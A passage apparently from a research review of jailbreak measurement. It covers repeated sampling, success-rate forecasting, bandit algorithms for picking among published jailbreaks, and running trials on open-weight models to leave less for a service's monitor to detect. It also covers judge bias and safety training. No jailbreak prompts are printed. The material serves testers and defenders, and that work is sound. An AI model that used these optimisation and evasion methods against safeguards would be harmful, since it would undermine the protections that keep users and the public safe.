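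The study also measured how much of the effect came from repetition. After 500 draws, the success rate with variants was 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% on GPT-4o and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times as high as those for 500 draws of the unchanged request. The rate for repetition alone on Claude must therefore have been about 19%, compared with 0.6% for a single query.

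A variant that worked once often failed when the team sent it again. Repeated attempts succeeded 15% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the model. Luck therefore played a large part, and a prompt that has succeeded once may not be a reliable jailbreak. But randomness in the model's choice of words can't explain everything, because the method still worked at temperature 0, where its final success rate was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1.

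Some requests were consistently harder than others across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many variants each one needed, the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Trying many variants evidently doesn't remove the differences between requests.

He and colleagues compared methods under a shared query limit, and Best-of-N started behind TAP, a method that uses another model to improve its prompts, but later overtook it. On Llama-3.1-8B, Best-of-N reached 43.5% after five queries, compared with 60.5% for TAP, and 96.0% after 100 queries, compared with 91.5%. A tester with a fixed set of templates at temperature 0 has no new attempts left after using each one, but a tester using random variants can continue indefinitely.

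### Predicting the result of many draws

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. Using only the first 1,000 text variants, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The power law is surprising because the chance that every draw fails for one request should fall exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with the Best-of-N data. Each request does follow the exponential curve, but enough of them have very low success rates that the average improves more slowly, following a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original study because its success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request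 had succeeded on this model within the allowed number of draws, so it lacked the very hard requests that produce the power law.

Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method. They described how success rates vary between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For large N, this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − cN^(−α)

where c and α come from fitting the curve to a smaller test. A low α means that many requests are very hard and progress is slow.

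Tests of the method covered three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. Using 100 draws per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 draws with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which inserts each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12 points on average. One reason is that it assigns zero chance of success to any request that had no successes in 100 draws, when the true probability may be one in 500.

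Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli borrows a "trap model" from physics, where it describes a particle that escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier of random height. In the jailbreak version, each request has a fixed barrier, and each variant adds a random one. The probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here α is the request's own barrier (unrelated to the α above), η is the barrier that the variant adds, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests and variants for a given model.

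Biroli fitted this model to results for 400 AdvBench requests with up to 100 variants each, then predicted the results for up to 10,000 variants on two small Qwen2.5 models. The predictions of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. The measured curve also became steeper as the number of variants grew, which a power law with a fixed exponent doesn't allow.

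An earlier study reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli suggests that this comes from the size of the test set. A set of 400 requests has a hardest one, and once only that request is left, the average follows its exponential curve. A larger set would probably contain harder requests and delay the change.

The evidence for the trap model comes from open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the variants added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the words, which a user of a hosted service couldn't do. Results from a smaller test with letter changes also fit the general form of the trap model, but with different numbers.

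The main judge was also unreliable. A manual check of one Qwen model's responses found that only 14% of those the judge had marked as harmful were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The predictions were about as accurate with the stricter judge's labels, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the success rates.

### New variants or the same prompt again?

Unlike the earlier forecasting methods, the trap model separates the number of variants from the number of responses to each one. If a tester tries V variants of a request and draws R responses to each, the chance of at least one success is

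1 − [average of (1 − p)^R]^V

where the average is over all the variants the tester might have picked. When every query costs the same, it follows that new variants are never worse on average than repeating one of them.

Trying several formats helps when some work better than others. Suppose half the variants of a request succeed with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.001. A tester who picks one variant at random and sends it ten times has a 45% chance of at least one success, because half the time the variant is a poor one and repeating it hardly helps. Sending ten different variants once each raises the chance to 65%. If all the variants were equally likely to succeed, both approaches would have the same chance.

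Generating another response to the same prompt can be more efficient than trying a new variant if it takes less computing power. A model has to process each new prompt before it can respond, but it can write several responses to a prompt it has already processed. Biroli calculates that, under those conditions, a handful of responses per variant can be the best use of computing power. This matters to someone who runs the model and pays for the computing, but not to someone limited to a fixed number of queries.

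The advantage of new variants depends on drawing them at random, but testers often know which formats are likely to work. In the test of 132 pairs, for example, fictional framing worked far more often than paraphrase, so a second attempt with fictional framing might well add more than a first attempt with paraphrase. Trying every known jailbreak on every request would avoid this choice, but *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) points out that this is likely to be too expensive for both attackers and testers.

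## How can a limited number of queries be divided among formats?

A tester with 70 formats and 1,000 harmful requests would need 70,000 queries to try every format once on every request. Most testers can't run that many, so they need a policy for choosing which formats to try. They can use one fixed format, pick a format at random each time, run a small trial and then use the format that does best, or keep adjusting their choice as results come in.

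### The bandit problem

Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each option is an arm, and each choice earns a reward, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The gambler sees only the result of the chosen arm.

Suppose a librarian recommends one of three novels to each of 100 visitors and later hears whether they enjoyed it. Novel A would please 60% of visitors, B 40% and C 20%, but the librarian doesn't know this. Recommending the same novel to everyone would please 60, 40 or 20 visitors, depending on the novel. Choosing a novel at random for each visitor would please 40 on average.

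The librarian could instead start with a trial that gives each novel to ten visitors. Across all the novels, about 12 of these visitors will enjoy their book. If the trial correctly identifies A as the best, the librarian can give it to the remaining 70 visitors, and about 42 of them will enjoy it, for a total of about 54. If B does better in the trial, the total is about 40, no better than choosing at random.

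Trying the novels to learn about them is exploration, and using that knowledge is exploitation. Regret measures the cost of not knowing the best arm from the start:

regret = T × μ − total reward

where T is the number of choices and μ is the best arm's average reward. For the librarian, T × μ is 60, so the regret is 20 for random choice and 6 for a successful trial.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that, with K arms, T visitors and a trial of suitable length, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). If we ignore the logarithm, which changes slowly, eight times as many visitors would raise this limit fourfold and halve the limit on the loss per visitor. Trials therefore work best when there are many choices to make and few arms to compare.

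Adaptive policies keep exploring as they go. One method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), always picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + β√(log N / n)

where n is the number of tries so far with that arm, N is the total number of tries and β controls the amount of exploration. An arm with few tries gets a large bonus, so one or two early failures don't rule it out. Another method, Thompson sampling, makes a random guess at each arm's success rate, based on the results so far, and picks the arm with the highest guess. The guesses vary more for arms with few results, so those arms still get some tries.

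### Seventy jailbreaks on 15 models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (June 2026) examines how well an attacker without special expertise could do by using a standard bandit algorithm to choose among 70 published jailbreaks, which serve as the arms. The researchers assembled 11,279 harmful requests, mostly from seven existing lists, and tested 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters.

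In the main test, the algorithm learned by trying one jailbreak on each of 9,036 requests. It then applied what it had learned to 1,239 other requests, without learning further. The learning phase took about 9,000 queries per model, compared with about 630,000 to run every jailbreak on the same requests.

With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling was the best of the bandit methods, with an average success rate 37 percentage points higher than random choice achieved. With five different jailbreaks per request, the average success rate reached 97%. The models ran on deterministic settings, so the gain from extra attempts came from changing the jailbreak, not repeating it.

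Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because only 16 of the 70 jailbreaks averaged 60% success or more. The best fixed jailbreak averaged 73%. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% in a variant of the test where the trial covered different subject areas from the final requests. The researchers say this variant changed the averages by at most about 6 points, so the gain over the best fixed jailbreak was probably between 6 and 18 points.

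Much of that gain came from choosing different jailbreaks for different models, which fits the earlier finding that no format works best on every model. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, one of the jailbreaks with the highest average success rates worked only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling found others that raised the rate to 49%.

Choosing a jailbreak to suit each request did not help. In the same variant, three algorithms that considered the content of the request averaged between 47% and 70%, less than Thompson sampling, which ignored it. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect the way they represented the requests as numbers. Getting more information about each trial request helped only a little. An algorithm that saw the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every trial request averaged 86.2%, less than two points above Thompson sampling, and used 70 times as many queries.

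A simpler policy would use the same 9,000 queries to try all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests, then use only the most successful one. The study reports only one test of this policy, on Llama-3.1-70B, with the requests in an order that the researchers chose to produce a poor choice of jailbreak. The selected jailbreak succeeded on 5.1% of the final requests, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling on the same order. An unrepresentative trial can therefore go badly wrong, but 129 randomly chosen requests would be very unlikely to make such a weak jailbreak look like the best, so the gap would normally be much smaller with random sampling.

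### How far do these results apply?

Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to 44% of the requests, so the 97% doesn't show how often the jailbreaks overcame a refusal. The 44% rate is high partly because nearly half of the final requests use technical language that can hide their purpose. Without a jailbreak, 50% of these requests succeeded, compared with 39% of the simpler ones. Choosing jailbreaks at random must have succeeded on roughly half of all requests, so it may have been hardly better than using no jailbreak.

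The same problem affects a test with only the ten weakest jailbreaks. Several bandit algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. But using no jailbreak would have worked nearly as well as the algorithms and much better than random choice.

The bandit methods also depended heavily on the trial. Among those that tried one jailbreak per request, success rates fell sharply when they learned from the final requests alone. That isn't surprising, since 1,239 requests allow an average of only about 18 attempts per jailbreak, and many of those attempts use weak jailbreaks. Continuing to learn after the full trial raised the success rates of two of the algorithms by 5 or 6 points.

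The preferences an algorithm learned on one open-weight model often worked on another. Preferences learned on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave a success rate of 87% on the 27-billion version, two percentage points less than learning on the larger model directly. Preferences learned on Llama-3.3-70B gave success rates of 83% to 91% on several Gemma models.

In the only test on a commercial model, xAI's Grok, preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave a much lower success rate of 21%. The researchers describe this test as preliminary, and the rate varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day. They don't report a rate for plain requests or for preferences learned on Grok itself, so it is unclear whether the learned choices were wrong for Grok or its filters blocked jailbreaks in general.

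### Ten queries per request

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 16 kinds of rewriting, such as role-play, code and encodings, with at most ten queries per request, and stopped each test at the first success. A version of UCB ordered the methods, using separate records for each kind of harm and updating them after every attempt.

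| | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, success rate | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| AdvBench, average queries | 5.98 | 4.14 |
| HarmBench, success rate | 60.7% | 68.1% |
| HarmBench, average queries | 6.24 | 4.63 |

Learning the order raised the success rate by 7 or 8 points and saved between one and two queries per request. The gain was much smaller than the 37 points in the other study, partly because ten queries are enough to try most of the 16 methods in any order. With 16 queries, the order would affect only how soon a method succeeded.

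The gain from the learned order over random order also varied between models. On AdvBench, it was 24 points for MAGIC-14B, an open-weight model with special safety training, but only one point for Llama-3.3-70B, where random order succeeded 98% of the time. It was about four points for GPT-5.4, where the learned order succeeded only 14% of the time. A better order can't help much when almost every method works or almost none does. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers calculated the random-order results from stored single attempts instead of making new queries.

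Wen and colleagues also measured union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one of the 16 methods succeeded. It was 72.6% overall, compared with 54.0% for the best single method for each model and list, chosen in hindsight. With the two lists combined in the same way, ten queries succeeded on about 70% of requests in the learned order and 63% in random order, so the learned order came close to the result of trying all 16 methods.

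These results also show a weakness of regret, which compares a policy with the best single arm. A tester who can try several formats on each request may do much better than that arm. On HarmBench, on average, about 11 of the 16 methods succeeded on at least one request where all the others failed. A policy that ranks methods only by their average success rates may never try the one method that works on such a request.

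### Starting from past results

A tester may already know which formats worked in an earlier test. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how useful that knowledge is, with 30 jailbreaks and five attempts at each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. The past success rates came from 50 AdvBench requests. The study also had a language model, GPT-4o, rank the jailbreaks for each request using descriptions of how they work. These are the success rates on GPT-5.2:

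| Policy | With past results | Without past results | With past results, guard classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 77.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o's ranking | 79.0% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o's ranking, adjusted by feedback | 79.8% | 61.0% | 34.6% |

When relevant past results were available, the simplest policy, trying formats in a fixed order, did almost as well as the others. Thompson sampling can do worse than the fixed order because it keeps trying weaker options. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt 50% of the time, compared with 59% for the fixed order.

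Without past results, the fixed order was random, and Thompson sampling, which learns from feedback, beat it by 45 points. The random order may have been unlucky, so the true advantage could be smaller.

Past results can quickly become out of date, as the last column shows. Adding a guard classifier reduced the fixed order's success rate from 77% to 19%, and the jailbreak that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. Feedback recovered part of the loss. A developer who tests a new defence using an old ranking could therefore overestimate the defence.

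The number of attempts doesn't include the tokens GPT-4o uses for ranking. On GPT-5.2 without added defences, ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request, while the attacks themselves used about 3,400. About 90% of the text given to GPT-4o was the same each time, so a service can store and reuse it at lower cost.

### Longer prompts or more attempts?

A tester who pays by the token also has to consider the length of each prompt. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long, harmless texts on related subjects to HarmBench requests. This raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B refused less often, but the success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, probably because the model had trouble carrying out the request in such a long prompt.

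To compare longer prompts with more attempts, Shah and colleagues assumed a fixed number of tokens, B. If a request has P tokens and the added text has L, the number of attempts is

N = B / (P + L)

With a total limit of B = 10,000 tokens and a request of P = 100 tokens, a tester can make 100 attempts without added text, or about nine with 1,000 tokens of added text in each. The researchers estimated each request's success rate p at different lengths of added text, then used 1 − (1 − p)^N to calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts.

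Whether to make fewer attempts with a longer prompt depends on how much the added text helps with difficult requests. Suppose it raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 20%. Nine long attempts then have an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for 100 short ones. But if short prompts already succeeded 5% of the time, 100 of them would have a 99% chance, so the long prompt would be a waste.

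In the researchers' calculation, adding some text was better than adding none at every budget they considered. The best length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000 tokens. For a budget of 50,000, it was 10,000 tokens, which allows about five attempts instead of 500.

The calculation probably underestimates how well short prompts work because it takes each success rate directly from 100 runs. This method did poorly in the forecasting test by Feng and colleagues because it misses rare successes. The calculation also leaves out the cost of writing the added text, which a tester can do once with a cheaper model. The result doesn't apply to every model, since the added text didn't help with Mistral.

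A hosted service may limit queries instead of tokens. A long prompt then counts the same as a short one, so the longer prompt is better whenever it raises the chance of success.

### What test budgets mean for a defender

Comparing success rates from different query budgets can badly mislead a developer. Nguyen and colleagues turned one method's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving methods equal budgets and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

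He and colleagues argue for counting queries to the target separately from other resource use, because services limit query rates and can suspend accounts. In their tests, one rewriting method averaged only 3.9 queries to the target per request but needed many more calls to a helper model. Those extra calls might not matter to an attacker with a cheap helper model, but they would matter to a tester on a fixed budget.

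*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives less weight to successes that took more queries. This is convenient for ranking methods, but a low score could mean either that successes were rare or that they took many queries. A graph of the success rate after each query, which He and colleagues use, distinguishes these cases.

Limiting the number of attempts protects some models more than others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3-8B within ten attempts, so a limit of ten would not have prevented any of these successes. Stronger models required more attempts, so a limit would have protected them more.

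Testers also have different aims from attackers. A bandit algorithm finds an effective format quickly but tries the others too few times to estimate their success rates well. *Red-Bandit* (2025) suggests using the algorithm's choices to identify a model's weak points, which works if the algorithm has had enough queries to explore. A tester who wants to know whether a change to the model fixed a particular format should still reserve some queries for that format.

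### Spotting repeated probing

An attacker who tests formats on the target service leaves evidence. The trial in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* took about 9,000 queries per model, nearly all of them harmful requests. An attacker could instead run the trial on an open-weight model and use only the best few formats on the service. The 21% success rate on Grok suggests that this approach is less effective, but it would give the service much less to detect.

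Most safety monitors look at one conversation at a time, so they can miss a pattern spread over many. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the related conversations together. The researchers designed the monitor for cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks. They then had six people try to defeat it over two months, using 1,159 user IDs.

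The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across conversations. A longer history within one conversation helped only at first.

False alarms are a serious problem. In a simulation of the split-up cyberattacks, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 85% of attacks but blocked something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks. Even at the lower rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 43,000 of them.

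Research on image classifiers has found similar problems. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a monitor looking for similar queries may flag harmless ones, such as successive stills from a security camera, and that attackers can evade per-account checks by using several accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is mainly about copying a model by collecting its answers, says that existing defences based on groups of queries probably detect attacks only in hindsight.

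Changing formats might also make probing harder to detect. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could delay detection by varying their vocabulary, which split related requests into separate groups. They changed the monitor to compare each request with several groups, but they didn't test it on attackers who switch between formats as different as verse and code. Requests in such different formats may be harder to link than those from Best-of-N, whose small random spelling changes leave most of the prompt the same.

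## How much of a measured format effect is an artefact of the test?

A format effect is the difference between two measured success rates, so anything that changes the measurement along with the format can look like an effect of the format. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a program that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model. The researchers read 50 of the translated responses from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only turned the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

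### Judges that react to the format

A judge's mistakes can distort comparisons between formats because they affect some formats more than others. *Depth, Not Breadth* used two judges to score the same 310,000 responses, some to requests written as code and some to requests with random letter changes. One judge was a guard classifier, and the other was GPT-5-mini, instructed to check whether the response completed the harmful task. On single draws, the classifier's success rates were higher than GPT-5-mini's by an average of 9.4 percentage points for code and 4.9 for letter changes. Using the classifier instead of GPT-5-mini would therefore have made code look more effective relative to letter changes.

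The likely reason is that guard classifiers can flag a response that only repeats the prompt's harmful intent, for example by copying the request into a comment in an otherwise empty program.

The two judges disagreed most on Gemma-2-9B with a defence that paraphrases each request before the model answers:

| Judge | Code, one draw | Letter changes, one draw | Code, 100 draws | Letter changes, 100 draws |
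|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 1.9% | 54% | 41% |
| Guard classifier | 8.7% | 18.2% | 94% | 99% |

Here the choice of judge determines which format looks more effective. The table also shows that the judges are only six points apart on code when scoring single draws. The study's 40-point disagreement arises over 100 draws, because a request then counts as answered if the judge marks any one response as harmful.

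Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5-mini agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels for 100 responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But those responses came from other models, and none came from repeated draws. The team had picked 30 of them because two other judges disagreed on them. The make-up of the sample implies that 19 of those 30 were code completions, so code seems especially hard to judge.

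Judges can also miss successes in an unusual format. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier found no successes among 150 attempts with a nested science-fiction format, while a language-model judge found 56. The team also had three small models rate the quality of ordinary answers on a ten-point scale, and rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Rating quality is a different task from detecting harm, but a similar bias could affect how judges score jailbreaks that change the style of the response.

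*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels. Five ran on the same language model, so the differences between those five came mainly from their instructions and procedures. One of the two test sets contained 330 non-refusal responses from GPT-4o mini to attacks that included code and nested fiction. People had labelled 73 of the responses successful jailbreaks.

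JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of these responses correctly. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's ASR is 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. An ASR can therefore be roughly correct even when many of the judge's decisions are wrong, and the errors might not cancel with another format.

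The most accurate judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the test set its developers created, which could have favoured it, and 95.2% of the time on the other, which they didn't create.

### How a judge can create a format effect

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, first as plain questions and then as code. The model gives harmful answers to ten requests in each format, so the format has no effect on the overall rate. The judge is good at recognizing harmful answers but often mistakes harmless code for harmful code:

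| | Plain | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful answers the judge finds | 9 | 9 |
| Other responses the judge marks as harmful | 1 | 18 |
| Measured ASR | 10% | 27% |

The judge's errors account for the entire 17-point difference, even though it classifies 179 of the 200 responses (89.5%) correctly. The second-best judge on the first of Mu's test sets had the same accuracy. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a false format effect. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* reports 94.71% accuracy for its judge, but readers can't tell from that single figure whether the errors are spread evenly across its 70 jailbreaks.

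Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge finds, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. Rearranging the formula gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For code, this is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%, the true rate. But the correction works only with separate error rates for each format. If the tester used the average FPR of 10.6% for both, the corrected rates would be about −1% for plain questions and 21% for code, making the false effect larger than it was before the correction.

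Sampling several answers per request would widen the gap. If the judge's errors are independent, a request that never gets a harmful answer has a 67% chance of being counted as a success within five samples when it is written in code, compared with 5% when it is a plain question.

### Answers that help nobody

Even a judge that recognizes harmful content may count answers that are too vague to use as successes. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT in 2024 because they found that earlier evaluations greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Its grader rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score described earlier depends on both ratings. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, a single rating point can decide the result, since an answer with ratings of 4 and 3 succeeds but one with two ratings of 3 fails.

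Some of the grader's instructions affect formats differently. The grader must ignore irrelevant material and treat an answer with no specific, relevant information as a refusal, which helps when a model fills a template with padding. It also ignores warnings and disclaimers, except in creative writing, where they make an answer less convincing. The same warning could therefore lower the score of a story but not of a direct answer.

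The score doesn't measure whether the instructions in an answer would work, since a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues add that checks on the original grader don't show that a different model would be accurate when following the same grading instructions.

*Depth, Not Breadth* shows how much a stricter standard can matter. The team tested its code format on Llama-3.1-8B with a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering. Over 100 draws, 67 of 100 requests got at least one response that the judge counted as a success. A second grading then sorted all 469 successful responses by severity:

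- 53% had structure but no substance, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task.
- 35% were partly concrete but not specific enough to use.
- 12% were actionable, with named materials, quantities or a specific procedure.

Only 24 of the 100 requests got an actionable response. With the same defence, the count fell from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma-2-9B.

The share of actionable responses was about the same without the defence, so the researchers attribute the mix of responses to the code format, which encourages a model to fill in a template. That is plausible, but they don't report the same grading for plain requests. So the result shows that 67 overstates the practical harm, but it doesn't show that code exaggerates success more than other formats do.

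### Capability lost under jailbreaks

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which got past safety training tended to reduce a model's capabilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) later measured losses of up to 91%. But some methods caused almost no loss. A method's success rate didn't predict the size of the loss, and more capable models didn't have smaller losses.

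In 2026, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost much less of their normal score under jailbreaks than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Haiku often failed to decode requests that a stronger model could read. With role-play and prompt injection, which don't need decoding, the models above Haiku generally lost less than 10%.

The two studies used different models and jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best result. This reasonably estimates what a determined attacker could get, but it understates the loss in an average attempt.

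The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the science test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on longer agentic tasks, the average loss for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was 40% with some of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice scores may therefore underestimate the loss on complicated tasks.

The risk that a measured format effect is an artefact is greatest when a small model has to decode a difficult prompt, because a count of non-refusals may then include many confused answers.

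### Comparing like with like

Even a perfect judge would not make every comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that, to ensure two ASRs estimate comparable quantities, researchers should first define what counts as success, which population of requests they care about and what the attacker can do.

Their main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on Llama 2-13B. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single final response, so the first attack had far more chances to succeed.

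Comparisons with plain requests can also overstate a jailbreak's effect when the jailbreak gets more attempts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best one succeeded on 88% of 160 requests to Llama 2-7B, with about 50 attempts per request, while a single plain attempt succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition could account for most of the apparent 57-point advantage.

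Sampling settings affect repeated attempts more than single ones. In another of their experiments, the average success rate for one response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. A format tested at a high temperature could therefore seem more effective than one tested at a low temperature, even with the same requests and number of attempts.

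The requests in a test may not be harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten of the 160 requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. If a model already answers most such requests when they are asked plainly, a format can't raise the success rate as much.

Other differences are easier to miss. The first role-play comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues changed the system message along with the format. Nguyen and colleagues used the same model to write persuasive prompts and judge the results. It gave those prompts a success rate of 52.7%, compared with 6.7% from a separate classifier. The two judges had different standards, so using one model for both tasks may explain only part of that gap. HarmBench's program counts a failed call to the judge as a safe response, so an outage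 while testing one format would lower that format's measured success rate.

Small samples add random error to all of this. With one response to each of n requests, the standard error of a success rate p is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose one format succeeds on 40% of a sample of 50 requests, and another succeeds on 50% of a separate sample of 50. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly negative.

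If both formats are tested on the same requests, researchers can compare them more reliably by looking only at the requests where the outcomes differ. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth*, letter changes succeeded on 16 of 100 requests and code on 13. The outcomes differed on 17 requests: only letter changes succeeded on ten, and only code succeeded on seven. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.63). Repeating a test can also change the result. When the team reran the code format on the defended Gemma model with a new random seed and different hardware, the number of successes fell from 15 to 8.

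### What to check in a reported format effect

The methods section and appendices of a paper should answer most of these questions:

- Did the researchers test the same requests in plain form, on the same model, with the same system message, sampling settings and number of attempts?
- Did the new format ask for the same thing, or did it also soften the wording or demand more detail?
- Does success mean the absence of a refusal, some harmful content, or an answer that someone could use?
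- Did people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each format, including responses that the judge marked as safe?
- Does the effect remain with a different kind of judge?
- Does the ASR count single responses or requests with at least one success, and did the researchers choose the format before seeing the results or report the best of many?
- Is the effect larger than the sampling error and the change between repeated runs?

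## What makes refusal hold when the format changes?

Developers can make refusal less dependent on format by training the model on a wider range of prompts, or by rewriting or screening prompts before the model answers them. Tests of these defences need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing every request that has an unusual format.

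### Safety training on varied prompts

If refusal fails because safety training covered too few kinds of prompt, the obvious remedy is to cover more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tried this on a large scale in October, mainly to improve refusal in languages other than English.

The starting set was 2,000 harmful English prompts, nearly all of which already used some kind of jailbreak. A language model replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled slots, so that it could translate and paraphrase the text without refusing. Filling the slots with harmful words gave prompts that a safety-tuned model should refuse, and filling them with harmless words gave prompts in the same format that it should answer. Having both should discourage a model from refusing every prompt in a given format, whatever it asks.

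In the first stage of training, models learned from example refusals and answers, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary instructions. In the second, they learned from pairs of their own answers, one better than the other. The table shows the results before training and after both stages, averaged over up to 60 languages. The requests come from HarmBench, which the team kept out of training. The last column shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

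| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers, with wrapper | Harmless requests refused, with wrapper | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 31.8% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 8.5% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 22.3% → 1.0% | 10.0% → 21.3% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 24.6% → 0.5% | 8.2% → 10.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

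All three models gave far fewer harmful answers, but the side effects varied. Olmo refused 28.4% of harmless requests after the first stage and about a fifth by the end. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, possibly because of the quality of the ordinary instructions in the mix.

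The gains seem to carry over to paraphrases, but the evidence is indirect because the study directly compared paraphrases with the main prompts only on seven models without this training. On all seven, paraphrases of the long, jailbreak-style prompts succeeded more often than the main versions, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Paraphrases of the short HarmBench requests succeeded slightly less often on six of the seven.

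Judging by the overall success rates, paraphrases rarely worked on the models with the new training. About two thirds of the translated test prompts are paraphrases, so if 1.4% of all prompts succeed on Apertus, the rate for paraphrases alone can't be much above 2%. However, the same language model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, and paraphrases from another source might succeed more often.

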